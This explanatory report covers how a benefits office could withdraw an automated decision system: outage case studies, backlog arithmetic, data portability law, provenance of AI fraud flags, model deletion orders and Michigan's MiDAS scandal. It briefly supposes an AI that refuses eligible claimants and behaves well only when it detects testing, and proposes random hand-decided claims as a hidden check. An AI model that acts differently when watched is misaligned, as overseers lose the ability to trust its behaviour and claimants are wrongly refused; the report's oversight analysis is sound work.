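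The effects varied widely within cancer care. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* (Flavin, O'Toole and colleagues, 2022) reports that all five public radiotherapy centres stopped treatment, which interrupted the care of 513 patients. Staff could not tell who was in treatment or how many doses each patient had received, so they used the national media to ask patients to phone in, and searched confidential waste bins for information. All five centres were treating patients again after 11 working days. Chemotherapy continued with little disruption because Ireland had not yet introduced electronic prescribing for it nationally.

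This comparison partly reflects differences between the treatments. A radiotherapy machine needs a computer to load the treatment plan, so a paper process could not have replaced the computer. But a printed list of patients and doses would have made the search through the bins unnecessary and helped the private hospitals that took over urgent cases.

*A resilient workforce* (Moore, Khurshid and colleagues, 2023) reports on focus groups with 36 Irish health workers. One participant called the effect "negligible" for services that still used paper records. Elsewhere, many staff had never recorded anything on paper and had to be taught by more experienced colleagues, who were in effect an unplanned on-call reserve. PwC likewise judged that services using paper were arguably the best equipped for a long outage, but took this as a sign of how much the health service needed to modernise.

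The paper process was slower and less complete. Without automatic prompts, staff may have left out information, and they later had to enter the paper records into the restored systems. Some data was permanently lost. The HSE spent €51 million on the attack in 2021, but it could not tell the Comptroller and Auditor General how much staff time the paper records and later data entry had taken. Other organisations therefore cannot use a figure from Ireland to budget for manual work.

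The best measurements of harm come from the United States. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked ransomware attacks to claims data from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Their working paper covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021, and compares those hospitals with others in the same state. According to the published abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), attacked hospitals treated 17–24% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38%.

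*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites the same research for an estimate of 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients. The working paper found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so the attacks may have hastened some deaths that would soon have happened anyway. It also found that nearby hospitals took in most of the displaced patients without a detectable rise in deaths there, but a benefits office has no neighbour that can take over its claims.

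In a more recent case, a battery fire at a data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took 647 government systems offline on 26 September 2025. Of these, 436 served the public, including welfare platforms (The Korea Times, 2025). Public offices went back to paper on the next working day (The Korea Times, *Network outage forces gov't services to turn to paper documents*, 2025). On the thirteenth day, only about a quarter of the systems were running (The Asia Business Daily, *Government Network Restoration Rate at 25.8%... 167 Systems Recovered*, 2025). Full restoration took 95 days, and by then the government counted 709 affected systems (The Asia Business Daily, *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*). A manual process that can last only a few days would have failed in both Korea and Ireland.

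Some agencies had no manual process to turn to. Newsday reported that after a ransomware attack on Nevada's state government in August 2025, the state put workers on paid leave, residents could not get driver's licences and employers could not run background checks. Full restoration took nearly a month. According to The Record, the state paid about $259,000 in overtime to 50 employees and $1.3 million to outside firms. These figures exclude the wages of workers on paid leave.

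### What drills can change

None of this research compares services that had drilled with services that had not. In Ireland, the pandemic served as an unplanned drill. Flavin and colleagues explain that the national radiotherapy team had met regularly since the pandemic began, so it could start work at once. The team reused pandemic documents on which patients to treat first and how to make up for missed doses. A January 2021 agreement, written for COVID-19 surges, let public patients use private hospitals. This is evidence that a practised team can act quickly, though nobody knows how much longer the interruption would have lasted without one.

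A planned outage can also serve as a drill. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that shut down its information system for about 90 minutes at two in the morning. Staff used emergency software to look up records and issued 22 prescriptions, which took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds to carry out. The hospital now has a measured time, but a short, announced outage at night is weak evidence of how staff would manage weeks of daytime work without the system.

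After its attack, the State of Nevada decided to hold more exercises with several agencies rather than a single team. The model office could run a similar exercise by switching off its AI for one working day, calling in its reserve and having everyone decide real claims. Even with the reserve's help, almost 500 of that day's claims would wait a little longer. But the office would learn whether the people on call still have working passwords and whether the payment team accepts a decision that didn't come from the AI.

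### How a backlog grows and shrinks

Suppose the model office stops its AI and needs six months to hire and train new staff. Its 40 caseworkers decide 4,000 of the 20,000 claims that arrive each month. The other 16,000 pile up, so the backlog reaches 96,000 after six months. The office then has 260 caseworkers, who decide 26,000 claims a month. Since 20,000 new claims still arrive each month, the backlog shrinks by only 6,000 a month and takes 16 months to clear.

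In general, the number of months needed to clear a backlog is

*m* × (*a* − *s*) / (*r* − *a*),

where *m* is the number of months with reduced staff, *a* the claims arriving each month, *s* the claims decided each month in that period, and *r* the claims decided each month afterwards. The result is very sensitive to *r*. With 220 caseworkers instead of 260, clearing the backlog would take 48 months. With the original 200, the office would never clear it.

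| Caseworkers during the first six months | Backlog after six months | Months to clear it | Longest wait for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 96,000 | 16 | 4.8 months |
| 40, joined by 60 on call after two weeks | 63,000 | 10.5 | 3.2 months |
| 100 | 60,000 | 10 | 3 months |

*The office has 260 caseworkers from the seventh month and always decides the oldest claims first.*

The extra caseworkers would also make hiring easier. To reach 260, an office with 40 caseworkers has to hire 220 people, so each experienced caseworker has five or six newcomers to train. An office with 100 has to hire 160, or fewer than two for each experienced caseworker. These ratios don't include the time that training takes away from deciding claims, so they understate the advantage of keeping more people.

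Keeping 100 caseworkers instead of 40 costs an extra $3.75 million a year until the AI is stopped. It adds no cost after that, because the office pays 60 more salaries for the first six months but can reduce its staff from 260 to 200 six months sooner. If the AI is stopped, the extra caseworkers spare claimants a total of 576,000 months of waiting. If the office expects to withdraw its AI once in 20 years, it pays about $130 for each month of waiting avoided, which may well be worth paying when claimants have no other income.

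The on-call reserve achieves almost as much and costs about $6 for each month of waiting avoided, though the agency also loses the work its members would have done in their other jobs. The reserve is the better choice for the model office if the agency can keep the 60 people trained and available. Otherwise, the agency would be paying for a reserve it can't use.

### Hand-decided claims as a comparison group

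Claims that people decide without the AI can also reveal that the AI is going wrong. If the office assigns claims at random, the caseworkers and the AI get the same mix of claimants, so a lasting difference in their refusal rates must come from how they decide. The office can make this comparison without waiting for anyone to appeal. Because these are ordinary claims, an AI that behaves well during tests has no sign that it is being tested. People who approve the AI's decisions cannot provide this comparison because they have already seen its answer.

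The number of hand-decided claims the office needs is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*k*] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Here *p*₁ is the caseworkers' refusal rate, *p*₂ is the AI's, and *k* is the number of claims the AI decides for each one caseworkers decide by hand (four in the model office). The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Suppose caseworkers refuse 20% of claims.

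| What the AI does | Hand-decided claims needed | Time in the model office |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses 25% of claims | 650 | 5 days |
| Refuses 22% of claims | 4,000 | 1 month |
| Refuses 21% of claims | 15,800 | 4 months |
| Refuses 30% of claims with irregular earnings and 20% of the rest | 170 with irregular earnings | 6 days |

The second and fourth rows can describe the same AI. If a fifth of claims involve irregular earnings, an AI that refuses 30% of those and 20% of the others refuses 22% overall. An office that looks at the right group finds the fault in a week instead of a month. But it has to think of the group beforehand, and if it checks 20 groups at this level, it should expect one false alarm even when nothing is wrong.

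Hiring more caseworkers would help only a little. With 100 caseworkers deciding half of all claims, the office would detect the smallest difference in the table after about two and a half months instead of four. The 40 it already has are enough for most purposes, as long as they receive a random fifth of the claims.

Medical statisticians have studied a similar arrangement as a way to update risk scores. When doctors act on a score, they change the outcomes it was meant to predict, so updating the score from those outcomes can make it misleading. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes treating some patients without the score and using their results for the update. These patients may get worse care, so the group should be no larger than necessary. The paper proves that the total harm need grow only in proportion to *N*^(2/3),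 where *N* is the size of the population, so a population eight times as large would have four times the total harm, or half as much per person. A comparison group is therefore easier to justify for a national agency than for a small town.

Refusal rates cannot reveal every fault. An AI that refused 500 eligible people and accepted 500 ineligible ones would leave the rate unchanged. An error that affects one claim in 10,000 would change the rate too little to distinguish from random variation. To catch errors that cancel out, experts have to check a random sample of decisions from both groups against the documents.

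### Cuts, mistakes and bias

A manager who has to save money can easily justify cutting spare capacity. After five years without a failure, the model office would have spent almost $19 million on 60 caseworkers whose work the AI could have done. Many people PwC interviewed in Ireland were frustrated that the HSE seemed to invest in new projects and features instead of maintaining the technology it relied on. Staff kept in reserve for a rare failure are at the same disadvantage against new projects when budgets are set.

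The reserve is easier to protect from cuts if it produces something every month. When caseworkers decide a random share of claims, cutting their jobs visibly reduces both the number of decisions and the checking of the AI. For people on call, a regulator could limit the AI's workload according to their number. For example, it could allow the AI to decide at most 1.6 claims for each one that the regular and on-call caseworkers could decide together. The model office, with 40 regular caseworkers and 60 on call, would be exactly at the limit. If it removed ten people from the reserve, it would have to take 1,600 claims a month away from the AI, and the resulting queue would appear at once instead of after a failure.

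Another objection is that manual work has its own errors and biases. Straw and colleagues report that laboratory staff put more wrong names and case numbers on specimens during a cyberattack. They also cite a study of hip-fracture patients in which the share who developed pressure ulcers in hospital rose from 2.1% before an attack to 3.1% after it. If the model office's caseworkers get 8% of claims wrong and its AI only 5%, the 4,000 claims decided by hand each month contain 120 more errors than if the AI had decided them.

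The office can correct many of these by running the AI on the same claims after the caseworkers have recorded their decisions, and sending disagreements to a second caseworker. A caseworker who sees the AI's answer first is no longer an independent check. The second caseworker will sometimes agree with the AI, so a difference between the groups is a reason to investigate both. Random assignment also lets the office compare caseworkers. If one refuses twice as many claims as the rest over several months, chance is an unlikely explanation, and a supervisor can read the files. This comparison would not reveal a prejudice that all 40 share, and an AI trained on their past decisions might have learned it too.

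## Data portability and the records a system leaves behind

Data portability is the ability to move records out of a system in a form that people and other systems can use. A caseworker who takes over a claim from the AI needs the claimant's file, which may be on the supplier's servers in a format that only the supplier's software can open. If the supplier returns the office's data as two million scanned pages without an index, caseworkers still can't find a claimant's payslips.

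Data portability is also a legal right of individuals. Article 20 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people move personal data they gave one organisation to another, for example when they change music services. The right covers only data that an organisation processes with consent or under a contract, so it seldom applies to a public benefits office. It also leaves out what an organisation has inferred about someone, such as a fraud score. A claimant who wants to see the score has to use the right of access in Article 15, and neither right helps the office leave its supplier.

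### What the office has to take with it

| Record | Why the office needs it after a withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Case files | Caseworkers cannot decide open claims without them |
| Inputs and reasons for each decision | Reviewers need the income figure the AI used that day, even if the tax office has since corrected it |
| Rules or model version in force | A fault may affect only the claims that one version decided |
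| Prompts and agent memory | The fault may lie in an instruction or in something an agent stored |
| Links to other systems | The office has to know who received the AI's outputs before it can warn them |

The version number can save a lot of work. If the AI started refusing people with irregular earnings after an update three months ago, the office has to review 48,000 decisions instead of the whole year's 192,000. Reviewers may also want to rerun old claims on the version that decided them, so if the office rents its AI, the contract has to guarantee access to old versions for reviews as well as for use as a fallback. The AI's written reasons are a poor substitute for rerunning the claims, because a model's explanation may not describe what produced its decision.

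Agent memory consists of the notes an AI agent keeps from one task to the next. The office should export these notes to inspect them, but should not load them into a replacement unchecked. If the old agent noted that builders without invoices are usually cheating, a new agent with the same notes might keep refusing those builders. Agents often index their notes with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a different model cannot interpret, so the office also needs the original text.

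To test whether its records are portable, the office can export 50 random cases and ask caseworkers to decide them with the supplier's software switched off. If the caseworkers can decide all 50, the office can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of its cases would fail the same test.

### How an office becomes dependent on its supplier

Dependence on a supplier usually builds through ordinary decisions. An office that handles claims, for example, stores them in the supplier's format because that is the default. It signs a three-year contract to get a discount and accepts a penalty for leaving early. Its staff learn one product, and other teams connect their own software to it. After a few years, the supplier can raise its price by almost the full cost of switching before the office would gain by leaving.

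When the AI is harmful, a delay in stopping it is likely to cost more than exit fees. In the two-year example, a harmful AI causes a net loss of $20 million a year, or about $1.7 million a month. If the office cannot stop the AI until it has moved its records, it loses $5 million during a three-month move and $15 million during a nine-month move. An office that already keeps a current copy of its records elsewhere can stop the AI on the first day and resolve any contract dispute afterwards.

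### What EU law requires of suppliers

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to switch. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets these limits:

- The supplier can ask for at most two months' notice.
- The switch then has to be complete within 30 days, or within seven months if the supplier can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer can extend this period once.
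- The customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. After a successful switch, the supplier erases it.
- From 12 January 2027, the supplier cannot charge for the switch. Until then, it can charge only its direct costs.

Notice and switching can therefore take three months normally and nine in a slow case, even if the customer asks for no extension. The duty to erase also creates a risk for an office that is withdrawing a misaligned AI. If the office gives notice in January and exports only its open cases, the supplier may erase the old decision logs in May, before many of the people the AI wrongly refused have appealed. The contract can set a later date for erasure, but only if someone thinks to include it before signing.

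The Data Act lets a supplier withhold data about the internal workings of its service if exporting it could reveal trade secrets, as long as withholding it doesn't impede the customer's switch to another supplier. A supplier might argue that this exception covers the AI's intermediate scores, which the next supplier doesn't need but a reviewer does. The Act's ban on exit charges doesn't apply to software built mainly for one customer, which may well include a benefits AI. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, outside basic infrastructure such as servers and storage, a supplier doesn't have to make sure that exported data works on the new system.

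Some of these rules may change. On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament should settle its position in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), so none of these changes to the Data Act is law yet. A compromise text in the Council would exempt some contracts signed by 12 September 2025 from most switching duties and expressly allow proportionate penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*. Greenberg Traurig adds that it is unsettled which software services the switching rules cover, and whether customers can use them to end a fixed-term contract early or only to demand their data.

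Financial firms such as banks and insurers face a stricter rule under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, available on EUR-Lex), which has applied since January 2025. A firm needs an exit strategy for every technology service that supports a critical or important function. It must identify alternatives, plan how to move its data to another supplier or back in-house, and test the plan. It must also be able to end the contract if monitoring reveals anything that could alter how the service performs, which would presumably include signs of misalignment. As a last resort, regulators can order firms to stop using a service from a supplier the EU has designated as critical.

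Firms may still treat the exit plan as a formality. FinTech Global's *DORA compliance* reports the view of Copla, which has a commercial interest in the subject, that many institutions think a termination clause and a notice period are enough. A service can then be "perfectly legal to terminate" but impossible to move. Neither DORA nor the Data Act requires a benefits office to test its exit plan.

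### What US agencies ask for

US federal guidance relies on the government's power as a buyer. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, directs agencies to pay attention to data portability and interoperability to avoid becoming dependent on one vendor. According to Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, the memo's directions extend from market research to contract closeout.

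The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has since written a contract clause for AI that took effect on 19 October 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). GSA adopted it as a deviation from the existing rules, ahead of formal rulemaking, so the wording may still change (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

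The clause combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and the buyer's own tests. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy this structure, though they may lack GSA's bargaining power. The benefits office could use the notice period to run the same claims through both models and check whether the new one refuses some groups more often. Such a clause helps only with planned changes, as does the notice that AI suppliers already give before they retire a model.

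### One false flag in four databases

An organisation that recovers all its records may still not want to trust them. Frimpong describes a data residue that builds up when an AI's scores and categories are fed back into an organisation's databases as if they were accurate. This residue gets harder to remove each time someone copies the data.

Suppose the model office's AI flags an innocent roofer for suspected fraud because his income changes from month to month. Routine data exchanges then copy the flag to other systems.

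| Database | Entry | What got lost |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits office, March | "Fraud score 0.91, model version 7" | Nothing |
| Fraud unit, March | "Suspected fraud" | The score and the fact that an AI produced it |
| Housing agency, April | "Fraud history: yes" | The fact that it was only a suspicion |
| Tax office, June | "High risk: reported by two agencies" | The fact that both reports come from one flag |

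The last entry is the most damaging because it makes a weak suspicion look like a confirmed one. Suppose 2% of claimants commit fraud, and the AI flags half of them along with 5% of honest claimants. By Bayes' rule, a flagged person has a 17% chance of having committed fraud. If the tax office treats the two reports as independent flags, it will calculate that chance as 67% from the same evidence.

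In September the benefits office withdraws its AI and deletes the flags from its own database. The other three copies are still in use, and the housing agency keeps turning the roofer down. In January the benefits office imports the tax office's list of high-risk people, as it does every year, and the roofer is under suspicion again. If the office then trains a new AI on that list, the AI will learn to treat irregular income as a sign of fraud.

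At these rates, the AI flags about 11,300 people a year, of whom 9,400 are honest. The 48,000 claims a year that the office's caseworkers decide without the AI are better training data, provided the caseworkers never saw the flags.

### Recording where each value came from

The office could have prevented much of this by storing each value with its origin. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published a common format for such records, PROV, in 2013. A PROV record links a piece of data to the process that produced it, the person or software responsible, and the earlier data it came from. In the roofer's case, the tax office's entry would point to the reports from the fraud unit and the housing agency, and both reports would point to version 7 of the AI.

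The agency can use these links to clean up its records. It should suspend any entry whose sources all trace back to the withdrawn AI, because that entry has no independent support. If an investigator separately found that the roofer had hidden a second job, the entry would also have a source independent of the AI, and the agency would have to review the case.

A record of each entry's origin saves the most work far from the source. Suppose the tax office has 60,000 people on its high-risk list, including 11,300 whose entries came from the AI. Without a record of origin, someone has to read all 60,000 files, which would take one caseworker 600 months at the model office's usual pace. With the record, the tax office can suspend the 11,300 entries the same day, and reviewing them would take one caseworker 113 months. The agencies can also share the results of one review instead of each doing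 its own.

A record of origin doesn't capture every influence. An investigator who has seen the AI's flag on a roofer may find the roofer evasive in an interview and write that down. The database will then list the investigator as the source, although the suspicion started with the AI. To catch this, the office would also have to log what the investigator saw before the interview. An agency can also lose the origin when it copies a value, so agencies have to agree on the format before they exchange data. Little of this information can be reconstructed afterwards.

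The GDPR already requires an organisation that corrects or erases personal data to tell everyone it passed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. An office that never recorded which agencies received its flags could rely on that exception and not have to warn them.

### Deleting the flag or keeping the proof

The roofer wants every agency to delete the flag. But if he lost a flat because of it, he needs to prove that the flag existed, which agency saw it and when. Deleting every copy would stop further harm but also destroy the evidence he needs.

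Under the GDPR, a person can ask an organisation to restrict unlawfully processed data instead of erasing it. The organisation then keeps the data but can use it for little except legal claims. The office could restrict everyone's flags this way by moving them out of its live systems into a sealed archive. Claimants, appeal bodies and courts could request individual records, but no caseworker or AI could search the archive.

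Frimpong recommends that one of the first steps of any withdrawal be to freeze an archive of the system's outputs, decision logs, alerts and data snapshots, with a timeline of the actions that followed each decision. Frimpong acknowledges that this asks organisations to preserve the evidence most likely to be used against them, and expects them to do so mainly where regulators or contracts require it. An agency that faces thousands of compensation claims could present deletion as a privacy measure, so another body should hold the archive or at least a copy.

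The Dutch tax authority's fraud list, FSV, illustrates both needs. About 270,000 people were on the list, some of them wrongly, and the authority refused some people payment plans for their debts because they were on it. The authority took FSV offline in February 2020, and the Dutch data protection regulator later fined it €3.7 million for keeping the list unlawfully. The authority was then able to write to people to tell them they had been on the list only because it had not destroyed it.

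Deleting a system's records after a fixed period is risky if the people in them don't know they are there. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI to keep its logs for at least six months, though lawmakers have postponed this duty. Six months is too short if an office takes a year to discover its wrongful refusals. A better rule would require the office to keep the records until it has told people about the error and their time to claim has run out. After that, the case for deletion is strong, because records of false accusations can leak, and a later government may decide to search them.

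People also need a way to find out what an archive contains. Turki (2026) notes in *Digitaler Omnibus* that Uber drivers have used access requests under the GDPR to defend their rights as workers. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*, the Council's position on the Omnibus would make it easier for organisations to refuse unfounded or excessive requests. The effect depends on how regulators interpret "excessive". A thousand similar requests from people the same AI refused might look excessive to the office receiving them, but they may be the first sign of a systematic fault.

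### Orders to delete models

Deleting records doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them, so regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete the model too. Most of the known orders come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law.

In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms built on data that its app Kurbo had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. The FTC said the chain's system had wrongly matched customers to images of suspected shoplifters, and that staff had followed and accused those customers. Rite Aid had to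 delete the images and any models developed from them, and tell outside companies that had received them to do the same.

The orders establish that a company may have to delete a model as well as the data used to train it, which gives developers a reason to record where their training data came from. The orders' practical effect is harder to judge. Everalbum had already closed its app and said that its newest model did not use the photos, so the order may have had little effect on the company. The FTC relies largely on companies' sworn statements that they have deleted everything. Deleting a model also leaves in place any other models trained on its outputs.

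The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates European regulators, wrote in December 2024 that they may also order the erasure of a model if its developer trained it on unlawfully processed data. The Council's position would allow a milder remedy in some cases. Cornelißen explains that under it, a developer who finds leftover sensitive data, such as health records, in a training set would have to delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs. Keeping the data out of outputs protects people from disclosure, but what the model learned from the data might still affect its assessments of them.

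A model trained on lawful data can still be misaligned, for example by refusing eligible people, and an order based on the origin of the data would not apply to it. The Rite Aid case comes closest to a withdrawal for harmful behaviour, because the FTC objected to how the system treated customers.

If a regulator ordered the model office to delete its AI at once, reviewers could no longer rerun old claims to find out which refusals the fault caused. The regulator could avoid this by banning the AI from live use immediately but keeping a sealed copy, with no connection to other systems, until the last review is finished.

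## The cost of decommissioning, and what happened in Michigan

Decommissioning is the planned removal of an AI system from service, including its data, contracts and links to other systems. The office ordered to withdraw the system has to pay for this work, and deleting the software is usually the cheapest part.

### What the bill consists of

Suppose the model office has prepared nothing and has to go back to deciding every claim by hand. As in the backlog example, the office needs six months to hire and train 220 people, and it pays them for three months before they can decide claims.

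| Cost | In the model office | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the system | $2 million for ordinary claims software | The office |
| Moving the data | $1 million to export, check and load the files | The office |
| Rehiring and retraining | $3.4 million in pay during training | The office |
| Interrupted service | 1.06 million months of waiting in total, if the AI stops at once | Claimants |
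| Running the old system until the new one is ready | $10 million, if the AI runs for another six months | Mostly claimants |
| Legal claims | Depends on how many people the AI harmed | The office, often years later |

The first three items total $6.4 million. An office that had spent the $3 million to keep its deployment reversible would have paid part of this in advance.

The interruption costs the office nothing. The office saves the salaries of 160 caseworkers for six months, then spends the same amount, 960 months of salary, employing 60 more caseworkers over the next 16 months than it will need later. The whole burden falls on claimants, who have to wait.

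The office can avoid the interruption by letting the harmful AI run until the new staff are ready. In those six months the AI does $15 million of damage and saves $5 million. The net loss is $10 million, or about $9.50 for each month of waiting that a claimant is spared. Many claimants would give up far more than that to be paid a month sooner, so the head of an office with no fallback could defend keeping a harmful AI running.

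The legal claims grow for as long as the AI runs, and withdrawing it doesn't create them. But people often sue only after an office has stopped a system and so admitted that something was wrong.

### How MiDAS accused people

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was short of money after the 2008 recession. According to Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, it owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and state auditors found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. In October 2013 it replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which cost about $47 million. MiDAS collected unemployment taxes from employers, paid benefits and looked for fraud. The agency wanted it to handle as much of the claims process as possible without staff, according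 to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* describes how an accusation came about:

1. MiDAS found a discrepancy between what an employer and a claimant had reported, and sent the claimant a questionnaire.
2. The claimant had 14 days to answer on paper, or 10 days online. If no answer came, MiDAS recorded deliberate fraud. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even when the claimant also indicated that the mistake was unintentional.
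3. MiDAS sent notices demanding the money back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount.
4. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS demanded payment and then had tax refunds intercepted. If that was not enough, the agency took part of the claimant's wages.

The program, which the court called "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", followed fixed "logic trees" and could not judge intent.

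Many of the discrepancies did not exist. Employers often reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with yearly income. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including those without work.

Other discrepancies probably arose when the agency moved its data. According to a Detroit Free Press investigation, reprinted in Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, some records from the mainframe never reached MiDAS, and others could no longer be reproduced even on the old system. MiDAS also could not read faxed forms that staff had scanned into a separate archive. One landscaping worker had truthfully reported quitting his job two months before the launch, but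 MiDAS still accused him of fraud. The agency would neither confirm nor deny a problem with the data. If the investigation is right, the agency's poor handling of the old system's retirement helped make MiDAS harmful.

Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff named in the federal case, had collected benefits in 2013. In May 2014 the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she had little reason to check because she was no longer claiming benefits. A year later it found her guilty of fraud for not answering and demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails, but she could not have known that the agency would treat not answering as an admission of fraud, because it had not stated this on the form.

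### What became of the adjudicators

In Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess*, Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a legal aid project for unemployed workers, said that MiDAS had replaced human adjudicators. Staff still opened some cases and decided others, but they used the same logic trees as the software, so a person who followed the rules would reach the same answer.

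The agency could have given its staff a larger role. CSG, the consulting company that managed the project, had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions and that an examiner review each one, although an examiner who disagreed with MiDAS would have needed a manager's approval. Staff had also hesitated to find fraud because they thought the consequences too harsh. CSG advised the agency to change that culture, and MiDAS removed most of the safeguard that the staff's reluctance had provided.

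### What the 92% and the 93% measure

News reports often give MiDAS an error rate of 92% or 93%. The two figures come from different groups of cases.

The 92% comes from appeals. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* reported the state Auditor General's finding that judges had affirmed 8% of the fraud findings brought before them and reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, and a judge who modifies a finding or sends it back has not necessarily cleared anyone. Metro Times, a Detroit weekly, reported that the agency was reviewing about 8,500 cases from the administrative court and had confirmed 8% of the findings it had checked by then.

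The 93% comes from the agency's 2016 review with the US Department of Labor. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The agency reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965.

By August 2017 the state had reviewed all 62,784 unappealed fraud findings, and the rate had fallen (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

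| Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| 92% | Appealed fraud findings that judges did not affirm |
| 93% | The first 22,427 findings the agency reviewed, which it reversed |
| 85% | 40,195 unappealed findings by the computer alone, which the agency reversed |
| 44% | 22,589 unappealed findings with some staff involvement, which the agency reversed |
| 70% | All 62,784 unappealed findings, which the agency reversed |

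If the first 22,427 cases were all among the 40,195 that the computer decided alone, the agency reversed about 74% of the others. The best single figure for the automatic decisions is therefore 85%. The 44% figure shows how little protection a human gives when working from the same rules and data. Investigators were not assigned cases at random, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure exactly how much they helped.

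Some claimants still owed money after a reversal. The state said that in most reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, attributed 72% of that year's reversals to spreading quarterly wages across weeks. The agency dropped those findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Many employers did not, so the agency probably cleared some people who had cheated.

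The number of victims is equally uncertain. The agency said in early 2017 that it was reviewing about 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people, and many later writers, including Carr, count all 40,000 as falsely accused. The final review covered 49,910 people and reversed about 44,000 findings, but some people had more than one finding. The plaintiffs in the federal case estimated that MiDAS played some part in fraud findings against 67,000 people, according to *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020).

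### Stopping the accusations

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, 22 months after MiDAS started. It had reason to act much earlier. In April 2014 a judge blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system" for the accusation against the landscaping worker. The next month, CSG reported that documents supporting older cases were often missing. The backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015.

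According to a later opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, gave the order after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that his advice against the fraud decision trees "went unheeded", though it is unclear whether he gave it to Moffet-Massey or her predecessor. In September 2015, a federal official wrote that an automated system may not decide that someone committed fraud. Moffet-Massey had already stopped this practice, but she still replied that the rules contained no such limit.

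The agency also had money at stake. A state fund that received penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The staff who complained deserve credit that the agency stopped before a court or regulator forced it to. A law passed in 2016 made the change harder to undo by prohibiting penalties based on a "computer identified discrepancy" that no person had examined (MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522* (2015) gives the text's history).

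The state kept collecting money after the automatic decisions ended. Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, had moved and said she never received the agency's letters. The state took almost $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages, and kept taking money until July 2016, nearly a year after those decisions ended. The agency began reviewing the old findings in 2016, but in January 2017 its lawyers were still opposing the cancellation of Cahoo's debt in bankruptcy. When the agency settled a federal lawsuit in early 2017, it agreed to suspend all collections that came from the automated system.

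### Eleven more years of MiDAS

The rest of MiDAS kept running because the agency needed it to collect taxes and pay benefits. In 2020 the pandemic brought up to 77 times the usual number of weekly claims, along with new federal programmes that MiDAS could not handle. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency told state auditors in *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023) that it could not make changes quickly because its system was aging and it depended on the vendor. After a court ordered the agency to halt some collections, its staff and the vendor took most of a year to change the software.

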